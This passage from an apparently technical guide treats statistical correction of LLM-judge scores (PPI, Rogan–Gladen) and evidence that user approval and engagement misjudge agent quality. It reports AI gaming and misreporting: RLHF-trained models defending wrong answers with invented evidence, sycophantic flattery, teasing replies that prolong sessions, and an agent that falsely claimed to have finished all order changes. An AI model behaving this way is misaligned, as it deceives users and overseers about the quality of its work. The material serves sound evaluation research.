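Here *n* is the number of conversations the evaluator scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct conversations in the labelled sample. For the shop, the three bracketed terms are 0.00002, 0.00048 and 0.00027. Dividing their sum by J² = 0.25 gives a variance of 0.0031, so the interval is 0.60 ± 0.11. Scoring a million more conversations would shrink only the first term, which is already negligible. For small samples, the full formula also adds a few imaginary successes and failures before calculating the rates, which makes the interval more reliable.

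Their simulations used a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the judge's errors cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. In a test on real votes between pairs of chatbot answers, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, depending on the model. But these intervals were between 0.18 and 0.27 wide, too wide to detect most nightly improvements.

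The shop could instead ignore the evaluator and average its 200 human labels, which gives 0.60 ± 0.068, a much narrower interval than the corrected one. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the labels only to estimate error rates, so it discards the direct evidence that 60% of the labelled conversations were correct. With an evaluator this weak, the correction is useful mainly for applying those error rates to a new batch that has no labels, but without labels the shop cannot check whether the error rates have changed.

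Better evaluators can beat direct labelling, but this is uncommon in the published tests. Choi and colleagues calculated how many labels each of their 56 pairings of judge and model would save with the Rogan–Gladen correction. Only six saved any on the text questions, and none did on questions with images. These figures are favourable to the judges because they leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers to estimate specificity. Claude Sonnet 5 grading GPT-5.5 needed four times as many labels as direct labelling. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on the chatbot votes, and none beat direct labelling, though the stronger ones were closer. One smaller judge did beat it on an easier benchmark.

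### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) bases its estimate on the human labels and uses the evaluator to make that estimate more precise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine-learning predictions. For the refund agent, it works as follows.

1. Average the evaluator's verdicts on the 10,000 unlabelled conversations, counting a pass as 1 and a rejection as 0. The average is 0.70.
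2. For each of the 200 labelled conversations, subtract the human verdict from the evaluator's. The 32 false accepts give +1, the 12 false rejections give −1, and the rest give 0.
3. Average these differences to get (32 − 12)/200 = 0.10. This correction is called the rectifier.
4. Subtract it from the average in step 1, which leaves 0.60.
5. Calculate the interval from the variance of the differences and the variance of the evaluator's verdicts, which both happen to be 0.21 here: ±1.96 × √(0.21/200 + 0.21/10,000) = ±0.064.

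The estimate is unbiased even if the evaluator is terrible, because the labelled sample measures the average error whatever its cause. A terrible evaluator does make the interval wider, and the basic method can then do worse than the labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this with a weight λ:

θ = human average + λ × (evaluator's average on unlabelled work − evaluator's average on labelled work)

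The method chooses λ from the data to minimise the variance. If the evaluator's verdicts are unrelated to the human ones, λ goes to 0 and the estimate uses only the human labels. For the shop, the best λ is about 0.56.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 0.70 | ± 0.009 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.60 | ± 0.109 |
| 200 human labels alone | 0.60 | ± 0.068 |
| PPI | 0.60 | ± 0.064 |
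| PPI++ | 0.60 | ± 0.058 |

PPI requires the labelled conversations to be a random sample of the work being measured. If the shop labels an easy month and applies the rectifier to a hard one, the estimate will be biased. Lee and colleagues show in simulations that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the share of good work changes, provided the judge's error rates stay fixed, but PPI does not. It is safest to label a fresh random sample from the agent being measured. PPI++ is then unbiased and gives the narrowest interval of the five methods.

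*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives an example of what can happen without the correction. Trained raters had scored 860 student essays on four topics, and the topics' average scores were almost equal. Six LLM judges scored the same essays, and their combined scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the human ratings. A standard test on the judges' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because the judges had overrated one topic by 0.15 points out of 5. After a PPI correction with 30 human-rated essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). When the analysis was repeated with 300 different choices of essays to label, the corrected test gave a false alarm 5% of the time, as it should.

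In the same paper's simulations with five-point ratings, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that such a judge's ratings have too little random noise to hide a small systematic bias, which is then mistaken for a real effect.

### Calibration borrowed from another agent

Labelling every version is expensive, so a team may want to calibrate its judge once and apply the same error rates to all of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this approach by comparing two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead with Mistral Large as the judge, so a negative number means that Qwen appears better.

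| Method | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |
| True difference | +0.048 | |

The shared calibration turned a small advantage for Gemma into an apparent deficit of 33 points, and the interval excluded the true difference. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (*J* = 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (*J* = 0.38). The correction divides by *J*, so when *J* is small, any mismatch in calibration causes a large error in the result. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the difference threefold.

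Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between them, with intervals. A clear difference is a good reason not to share calibration, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, for example, the intervals for the difference in *J* included zero, and the two models were almost equally accurate. But with shared calibration, the corrected estimate put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

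Every accepted rewrite of a self-improving agent is in effect a new model. The shop's drop in specificity from 0.60 to 0.30 is a difference in *J* of 0.30. Such differences are likely because the gate tends to accept versions whose failures the evaluator misses.

### How many labels are enough

Estimating θ, the share of work that is correct, to within ±*d* at 95% confidence takes about 3.84 × θ(1 − θ)/d² randomly sampled human labels. If the evaluator has also scored a very large number of conversations, using PPI++ multiplies this number by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and the human ones. The shop's evaluator has a ρ² of 0.29. The figures below assume that θ is about 60%.

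| Interval | Labels alone | With the shop's evaluator (ρ² = 0.29) | With a better evaluator (ρ² = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ± 10 points | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| ± 5 points | 370 | 260 | 180 |
| ± 2 points | 2,300 | 1,650 | 1,150 |

When the evaluator has scored only a limited number of conversations, the saving is smaller. Arawjo gives a formula for the effective sample size:

effective labels = labels / [1 − ρ² × (1 − labels/total)]

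Combined with judge scores for about 10,000 conversations, the shop's 200 human labels are equivalent to about 278 human labels. In Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 (a kappa of about 0.6) multiplied the effective sample size by about 1.5. Below a ρ² of about 0.2 (a kappa of about 0.43), the gain was too small to justify using a judge. These thresholds help decide whether a judge saves enough labelling to be worth running, but meeting them doesn't justify using its raw scores.

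Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each version compared, and the accompanying software won't run corrected tests with fewer than 15. These minimums help keep the statistics valid, but the estimate can still be imprecise. For an agent that is right 60% of the time, 30 labels give an interval of about ±18 points. Combining them with 300 conversations scored by a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 gives only the precision of 47 labels. Even if the judge agrees with the human labels on all 30 conversations, its true disagreement rate could be almost 10%. PPI would estimate the judge's error as exactly zero in that case, so Arawjo suggests adding one imaginary false accept and one imaginary false rejection to each version's labelled sample.

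Dorner and colleagues prove that if the evaluator agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the agent is itself correct, then ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. The evaluator can then at most double the effective number of labels, however many outputs it scores. This is roughly because its errors are at least as common as the failures it is supposed to count. They also prove that no other unbiased method can do better than PPI++ with the same random sample and pass-or-fail verdicts, unless it models how the scores depend on the content of each task.

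The limit doesn't yet apply to the shop, whose evaluator agrees with the labels 78% of the time while the agent is right 60% of the time. If the agent's accuracy rose to 90% and the evaluator kept its original error rates, the evaluator's agreement would rise to 87%, which is below the agent's accuracy, and ρ² would fall to 0.18. The shop's 200 labels would then be about as informative as 240 labels used without the evaluator. An evaluator's raw agreement can therefore rise while the evaluator becomes less useful for measuring the agent.

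In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues found savings beyond a factor of two only when strong models judged clearly weaker ones. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem applies to any models, provided the judge is no better at judging than the agent is at the task. The saving can be larger where checking is easier than doing. An evaluator that makes half as many mistakes as the agent could save up to a factor of four, and a refund evaluator with access to the payment ledger might be that accurate.

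Specificity is especially hard to estimate when failures are rare. If 5% of refunds go wrong, a random sample of 200 contains about ten failures. An evaluator that rejects six of them has an estimated specificity of 0.60, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.83. The shop could find more failures by labelling extra conversations from groups where they are common, such as refunds with several items. It would then need to weight each group by its share of all conversations so that the estimates reflect the agent's overall work.

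Grouping can also reduce the error in estimates of overall accuracy. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence, then sampled 200 for checking. Sampling each group in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.46 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Taking the same number from every group raised the error to 4.56 points, because most answers were in a few large groups and too many labels went to the small ones. The stated confidence was badly calibrated, but this didn't bias the estimate because the method used it only to form groups.

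### When the human labels are wrong

The calculations so far treat the labeller's verdict as the truth. If the labeller reads only the chat, as could happen in the jacket case, and marks 20 of the 80 failed refunds as correct, the labelled accuracy rises from 60% to 70%. More labels from the same person would narrow the interval around 70% without correcting the error.

The evaluator's apparent quality depends on which failures the labeller missed. The middle column below assumes the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the evaluator's. The last column assumes the evaluator also passed all 20 failures the labeller missed, perhaps because the agent sounded confident and kind.

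| | Accurate labels | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy according to the labels | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Apparent specificity | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Raw agreement | 78% | 76% | 88% |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

Label errors unrelated to the evaluator's own make it look slightly worse than it is, while shared errors make it look much better, raising kappa from "moderate" to "substantial". Neither PPI nor the Rogan–Gladen formula can detect errors that are already in the labels. In both cases, the labelled accuracy equals the evaluator's pass rate of 0.70, so the PPI rectifier is zero, and the Rogan–Gladen formula also returns 0.70.

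Averaging several labellers removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but not those they all make because they can't see the ledger. The shop could instead check a smaller random set of labelled conversations against the ledger and correct the labels in turn. Here the labellers have a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 60/80, or 0.75, so the same formula gives (0.70 + 0.75 − 1)/0.75 = 0.60. The final interval should include the uncertainty this second correction adds. If the labellers can easily check most conversations against the ledger, it is simpler for them to do so from the start.

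Labels from a model need the same scrutiny. In Wahi's code-quality tests, human experts scored 15 of the 54 items, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. Wahi acknowledges that the agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with another model. Any error shared by that model and the judge would count as agreement. The limit that Dorner and colleagues proved also applies to human crowdworkers, whose labels are a poor substitute for expert ones if their majority verdict is less accurate than the agent.

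### Separate labels for tuning and testing

Most teams adjust an evaluator before relying on it, by rewording its instructions, adding examples or moving the cut-off. If they then test it on the same labels that guided those adjustments, the evaluator will look better than it is. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 100 labelled conversations, and every prompt has a true agreement of 78%. Chance gives each prompt's measured agreement a standard deviation of about 4 points. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will show about 86% agreement on average, but only 78% on new conversations. Prompts for the same model tend to make similar mistakes, so the real inflation is usually smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

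The remedy is to split the labelled conversations at random before anyone reads them, then tune the evaluator on one part and use the other to estimate its error rates or the PPI rectifier. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues require the predictions to come from a rule that is independent of the labelled data. Tuning on that data breaks the requirement, and the rectifier would then understate the evaluator's errors on other conversations. Arawjo counts even informal changes as tuning, such as editing the prompt after reading a few disagreements. Conversations used as examples in the evaluator's prompt also belong in the tuning part, and several conversations with one customer about the same refund should stay in the same part. If the team resumes tuning after seeing the test result, it needs new test labels.

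A held-out set can also show when tuning has changed an evaluator's leniency without improving its judgement. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the mix of accepted and rejected examples in a judge's prompt, then compared the judge with human consensus on 200 answers from each of two video question-answering datasets. Prompts with mostly accepted examples made the judge pass more answers, but its kappa was only about 0.2, no better than with a balanced prompt. Prompts with mostly rejected examples did not make it correspondingly stricter, at least within the range tested. Across all conditions, kappa between the judge and humans ranged from 0.17 to 0.36, while the human annotators reached 0.69 with one another. A team that looked only at pass rates could have mistaken the judge's leniency for an improvement in the agent.

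## Studies of users: what approval and engagement respond to

An evaluator looks better than it is when human labellers miss the same failures it does. If a gate relies on ratings, thanks or return visits, users are in effect the labellers, so it matters what they respond to besides correct work.

### Agreement and flattery

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 800 people in the United States to discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that endorsed their actions or one that disapproved of them. On seven-point scales, people who got the endorsing model rated the quality of its answers 0.46 points higher and were 0.61 points more inclined to use it again. They were also 1.03 points more certain that they had been in the right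 and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends.

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma taken from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged that the person was in the wrong. Participants rated an AI reply higher in quality when it contradicted this verdict than when it agreed, by 0.64 points in one experiment and 0.90 in the other. Telling participants that a human had written the reply raised its ratings but didn't change how much it swayed them.

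Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with disapproval, so people may have been reacting to criticism as much as to flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral model. In that study, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models, then chose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, whereas those who chose the challenging model more often cited objective advice. In a separate comparison, participants rated the sycophantic model 0.54 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for emotional support, but no higher for practical information.

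More flattery doesn't always win more approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one language model: an ordinary one given only the task, two instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. In two studies with 398 people in total, participants either debated policy questions with one version or got its feedback on emails they had written. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly above the ordinary one. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so a small difference could have gone undetected.

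A larger experiment found that making a model more sycophantic lowered users' approval of it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people state which way they were leaning on decisions such as investments and charitable giving, and then decide. The ordinary model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning, and a deliberately sycophantic version was 59 points more likely. Participants found the sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be about as validating as users want.

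If so, a gate based on approval might not make an ordinary model increasingly flattering, but it could still reject a rewrite that makes the model franker. For example, it might reject a version of the refund agent that says clearly that the return window has closed.

The result also depends on who gives the approval. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an LLM judge to measure how far answers agreed with the user in three large sets of human preferences. They took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. Overall, the difference was 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was 23.4 points among voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two chatbots' answers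 to their own questions. It was −2.3 points among annotators recruited from five countries for research on diverse values.

The wording of the question matters too. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) asked people directly about sycophancy, and they rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher for it than less sycophantic ones. Yet people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the endorsing model "objective" or "fair". People may recognise flattery when asked about it but not mark an answer down for it when asked about quality.

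### Confident wording that hides errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to write either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers for quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers sounded. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves and found more factual errors than the crowdworkers had, who missed the most in assertive answers. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness ratings correlated with quality scores at 0.68, but this doesn't establish that tone raised the scores, because better answers may also sound more confident.

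Training on human verdicts can make this problem worse. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), optimises a language model against a reward model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) applied RLHF to a small language model that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. They paid 35 people to judge whether the answers were right, giving them three minutes per answer and double pay for a correct verdict.

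| Reward model trained on | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on this kind of task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The model's accuracy barely changed. It had learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and arguments with subtle fallacies. In a similar experiment with programs, judges had ten minutes and could run the code, but the share of wrong programs they accepted still rose by 18.3 points.

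On the first task, the human judges' specificity fell from 0.59 to 0.35. Labellers' error rates can therefore go out of date when the agent changes, just as an evaluator's can. If the shop measured how often its labellers missed failed refunds under the old instructions, it would need to do so again after rewriting them. Wen and colleagues used models that are now old and judges who had little time, so their percentages may not apply to current agents and careful labellers. Customers using the chat, however, are also likely to be short of time.

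More recent studies had mixed results. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and misleading but literally true statements became more common in simulated sales conversations. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), researchers attached high or low confidence indicators to correct and incorrect answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. A high-confidence indicator raised the average perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77, about as much as being correct did. Both effects were small, so readers could hardly tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

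By contrast, *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from chatbots, found that accuracy affected trust more than anything else and that tone had little effect. This was a weak test of tone, though, because participants tended to perceive the chatbot as confident even when its wording was tentative.

### Ratings given before the harm is visible

A user can also approve of a conversation and regret it later. Sharma, McCain and colleagues' *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. An automated classifier looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, or in which users left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. In one pattern, Claude wrote the full text of romantic messages, and users appeared to send them and return for the next instruction.

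Users gave a thumbs up to these conversations more often than average, for all three kinds of risk. When the transcript showed signs of actual harm, approval was well below average if users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its moral judgements, and these users often expressed regret. Approval was still above average if users had come to hold false beliefs, probably because most of them hadn't realised the beliefs were false. The jacket customer likewise expressed thanks nine days before discovering the problem.

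The comparison is observational, so Sharma and colleagues don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who want reassurance may give high ratings to anything supportive. Severe cases were also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common kind, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000.

An evaluator trained partly on human preferences does not necessarily copy this pattern. When Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose among up to 32 answers, the share of answers that encouraged such reliance changed little. The model had also been trained for honesty and harmlessness, but it still did not reliably select against such answers.

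### Who leaves feedback

A thumbs-up rate describes only the users who chose to rate. Suppose 700 of the shop's 1,000 customers are satisfied with their conversation and 300 are not. If 2% of the satisfied customers and 6% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the shop receives 14 thumbs up and 18 thumbs down, an approval rate of 44%. The nightly rewrite then adds an instruction to ask for a rating whenever a customer says thank you, and 6% of satisfied customers now leave one. The shop receives 42 thumbs up and 18 thumbs down, so approval rises to 70% although the service has not improved.

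More ratings won't remove this bias, because it comes from who responds. Prediction-powered inference requires a random labelled sample for the same reason, and volunteers' ratings are not a random sample.

Feedback inferred from conversations is also selective. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 conversations with a free chatbot whose users had agreed to share their logs. They found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages from users, and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. These figures include only users who wrote at least twice, so they omit anyone who stopped after the first answer, whether because it was good enough to need no reply or because it was bad and they gave up.

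Changes in feedback over time are particularly hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations became more common in Claude's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but could not tell whether the conversations or the people leaving feedback had changed. They suggest that a more capable model may draw fewer complaints about basic failures, so other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the feedback. A self-improving agent can cause the same problem, because each accepted change can alter who responds as well as what they think.

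### Engagement and what users say they want

Some of the best evidence on engagement comes from social media, where companies have optimised for it for years. Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They showed the person both sets in random order and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see others like it.

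People wanted the engagement-ranked tweets only slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and among political tweets they preferred the recent ones by 0.18. The engagement-ranked tweets were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site, so a company that looked only at time spent would have concluded that users preferred it.

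Asking people what they want is an imperfect remedy. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference, anger and partisanship fell. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. This analysis was exploratory and had few tweets to choose from, about half of which the engagement algorithm had selected. A larger pool might have contained more civil tweets from opponents.

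In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation of why use can differ from preference. In their model, each user has an impulsive system and a reflective one, and the impulsive system can keep the user on a platform after the reflective one would have stopped. A company that sees only its users' behaviour can therefore be misled about what they want, even if it sincerely wants to help them.

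Suppose, as a simplified example, that an assistant has four useful replies to offer, each worth 1 to the user. The fourth reply and every later one end with a teasing question that keeps the user for one more reply with probability *p*. The expected number of extra replies is p/(1 − p), and each one wastes user time worth 0.5.

| Version of the assistant | Useful replies | *p* | Expected session length | Expected value to the user |
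|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0.2 | 4.25 replies | 3.9 |
| More useful | 8 | 0.2 | 8.25 replies | 7.9 |
| More teasing | 4 | 0.8 | 8 replies | 2.0 |
| Even more teasing | 4 | 0.9 | 13 replies | −0.5 |

The "more useful" and "more teasing" versions have nearly the same session length, but the more useful one is worth about four times as much to the user. A gate based on session length would choose the last version, which is worse than having no assistant. Users who realise this may delete the app, and then engagement drops from 13 replies to none. Kleinberg and colleagues' model also produces a sudden departure after a long rise in use. In their analysis, whether more engagement is good for users depends on which features of the content the company changed to get it, and engagement data alone do not reveal this.

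### When leaving means success

For some tasks, a good answer ends the session. Someone who searches for tomorrow's weather and reads the forecast on the results page has no reason to click on anything. In 2009, the Google researchers Jane Li, Scott Huffman and Akihito Tokuda used the term "good abandonment" for searches that end without a click because the results page met the need. They found that it probably accounted for a substantial share of abandoned searches, especially on phones. A metric that rewards clicks or long sessions would count these successful searches as failures.

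Customer-service companies sometimes assume that a customer who simply leaves a conversation has been helped. Intercom, for example, charges for such conversations. This assumption makes sense for a question about opening hours, because the customer can see whether it has been answered. But a customer who asks for a refund may leave satisfied and discover later that the refund failed.

Suppose the refund agent gets 600 of 1,000 refunds right, and 90% of the customers it serves correctly leave without asking for more help. How well leaving indicates a correct refund depends on how many of the other 400 customers also leave without asking for more help.

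| | Most failures are visible in the chat | No failures are visible in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with a failed refund who leave | 30% | 90% |
| Total departures | 660 | 900 |
| Apparent resolution rate | 66% | 90% |
| Share of departures with a correct refund | 82% | 60% |

A user's departure is fairly good evidence of success only when failures are visible. Otherwise it is no evidence either way, since 60% of all refunds were correct anyway, yet the apparent resolution rate is much higher than that. A gate that rewards departures would therefore favour a version of the agent that hides its failures better.

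Waiting before counting a success helps only if the customer discovers the problem in time. The jacket customer took nine days, longer than Zendesk's 72 hours, and then opened new chats, which would not have triggered Intercom's cancellation rule. Both companies could have recorded the case as a success.

### When users are the better judges

Users can still be good judges, because they know what they were trying to do, while a hired rater has to guess. For one of the preference datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, crowdworkers had to choose answers as if they had written the requests themselves. Many requests also have no hidden outcome to check. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked 50 conversations and found factual claims in only 12 of the responses. Most of the rest dealt with recommendations, emotional matters or general questions, where the quality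 of an answer depends in large part on the user's opinion.

Nine of those 12 factual responses contained an error, and in two cases the user chose the option with the most mistakes. But one user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it invented something. A hired rater without that expertise could easily have missed the invention.

Agreement often deserves the approval it gets. When the user had made a valid factual claim, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a clear preference for more agreeable answers, of about 14 percentage points in two of the three datasets. A judge that penalised all agreement would mark down good answers.

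Users may also discount flattery that they expect. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to the ordinary model improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations, even though the model favoured arguments for what people were already inclined to do. Talking to the model also brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, although most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that it would drive them apart.

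Approval comes closest to being the goal itself when someone wants comfort, but even then it matters when approval is measured. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people either talk to an assigned model every other day for three weeks or use no AI. People assigned the sycophantic model consistently felt better and more understood after their conversations than those assigned the neutral one. By the end, however, they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7) and felt no better understood by other people. Ratings collected after each conversation would have missed this lower satisfaction.

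The tasks below differ mainly in how much the user can see when giving a verdict.

| Task | What the user can judge at the time | What needs another check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tone of a birthday message | Almost everything | Any facts it mentions |
| Recommending a restaurant | Whether the suggestion appeals | Whether it is open, and how the meal was |
| Explaining a refund policy | Clarity and courtesy | Whether the explanation matches the policy |
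| Issuing a refund | Clarity and courtesy | Whether the money arrived |
| Writing software | Whether it does what the user tried | Untested inputs and security |
| Advising on a quarrel | Whether the user felt heard | The other person's side, and later regret |
| Giving medical information | Whether it was understandable | Accuracy, checked by a clinician |

A task can rank higher on this list when the user has relevant expertise. A programmer who reads and tests the code sees much more than a customer who only runs it, so the programmer's approval is better evidence that the code is correct.

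## Audits of satisfaction signals against task outcomes

Customer satisfaction is probably a weak guide to whether an agent completed a task when the customer cannot see the result. An audit can measure how closely the two match by comparing satisfaction ratings with verified outcomes for the same conversations. Perhaps the most detailed such audit for customer-service agents is *GAUGE*, by Bodhwani and colleagues at Amazon.

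### How the GAUGE audit worked

The study tested 25 agent configurations, built from six companies' language models and mostly run at two temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is). The agents handled retail and airline tasks from τ²-bench, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customers. This produced 3,691 transcripts, each with a verified outcome. The outcome check for airline tasks is entirely rule-based. For retail tasks, a language model also checks part of the result, but its check changed the verdict in only 4.5% of the cases where it applied.

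Three kinds of scorer then rated conversations from 1 to 7 without seeing the verified outcome.

| Scorer | Evidence | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-aware judge (an LLM) | The full transcript, with tool calls and the customer's goal | Is this agent fit to release, given its compliance with policy and whether it resolved the task? |
| Simulated shopper (an LLM) | Only the messages a customer would see | How did the conversation feel? |
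| Human panel | Only the messages a customer would see | How did the conversation feel? |

The three panel members each rated the same 150 transcripts. They were warned in their instructions that an agent "can feel great yet not actually solve your problem" and were asked to rate only the experience. The audit therefore tested whether a good experience tends to go with a good outcome, since the raters were not trying to catch failures.

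The 150 transcripts seem to come from the side experiment with twelve versions of one agent, because the paper gives panel averages for each version. The researchers had weakened four of these versions with tight limits on output length, number of steps or errors. The sample contained 86 failed tasks and 64 successful ones, a higher failure rate than in the main set.

### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

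Bodhwani and colleagues counted a conversation as satisfactory if the panel scored it at least 5 out of 7.

| | Satisfactory | Not satisfactory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 17 | 47 | 64 |
| Task failed | 23 | 63 | 86 |
| Total | 40 | 110 | 150 |

Of the 40 conversations rated satisfactory, 23 (57.5%) had failed. That is almost identical to the base failure rate of 57.3% in the sample, which was rich in failures. Used as an evaluator, the panel would have passed 27% of the successful work and 27% of the failed work, so its Youden's *J* is zero.

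The full range of satisfaction scores was no more useful, with a correlation with success of −0.147, not clearly different from zero. In a random pair of one successful and one failed conversation, the successful one had the higher satisfaction score only 44% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance. The panel also rated respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return, but between 56% and 64% of the conversations that scored highly on these questions had failed. The answers overlapped so much that they probably reflect one general impression of the conversation and add little independent evidence.

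One retail customer asked to change all pending T-shirt orders to a particular purple shirt. The agent reported that it had completed both modifications, and the customer left satisfied. The panel gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7. Of the agent's 13 tool calls, 12 were correct, but it had missed one pending order.

Satisfaction also depended on the customer's personality. The researchers gave the simulated customers six personalities, and average ratings ranged from 3.5 to 5.4 across them. Agents succeeded equally often with anxious and sceptical customers (38% of the time), but the two groups' ratings differed by 1.2 points. If a shop uses satisfaction ratings to compare each night's rewrite of its agent with the previous one, a change in its mix of customers could therefore look like a change in the agent.

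The panel result is imprecise because it includes only 40 satisfactory conversations. The 95% interval for the 57.5% figure runs from about 42% to 71%, and *J* could be from about −0.14 to 0.14. The data rule out a strong relationship between satisfaction and success in this sample, but not a weak one.

Some of the study's other results do suggest a weak relationship between customer satisfaction and task success. With the original simulated customer, the agents failed 68% of all tasks, but only 52.9% of the conversations that satisfied the customer. When the researchers used GPT-5.4 as the customer instead, those rates were 79% and 69.8%. Satisfying conversations therefore failed somewhat less often than average, but still far more often than the 20% that the researchers consider the most a valid gate should allow.

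The replication on mathematics tutoring has a similar limitation. People had given 31 tutoring conversations at least 8 out of 10, and in 12 of these (38.7%) the answer was wrong. The test compared this rate with the 20% ceiling rather than with the failure rate across all 50 graded conversations, so it shows that people can be pleased with wrong answers, but not that their ratings contained no information. In one case, a tutor correctly worked out that each of 11 players makes 30 passes, then gave the total as 165 instead of 330. The human rating was 10 out of 10, so users can miss errors even when the conversation contains everything needed to catch them.

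### What changes when the judge can see more

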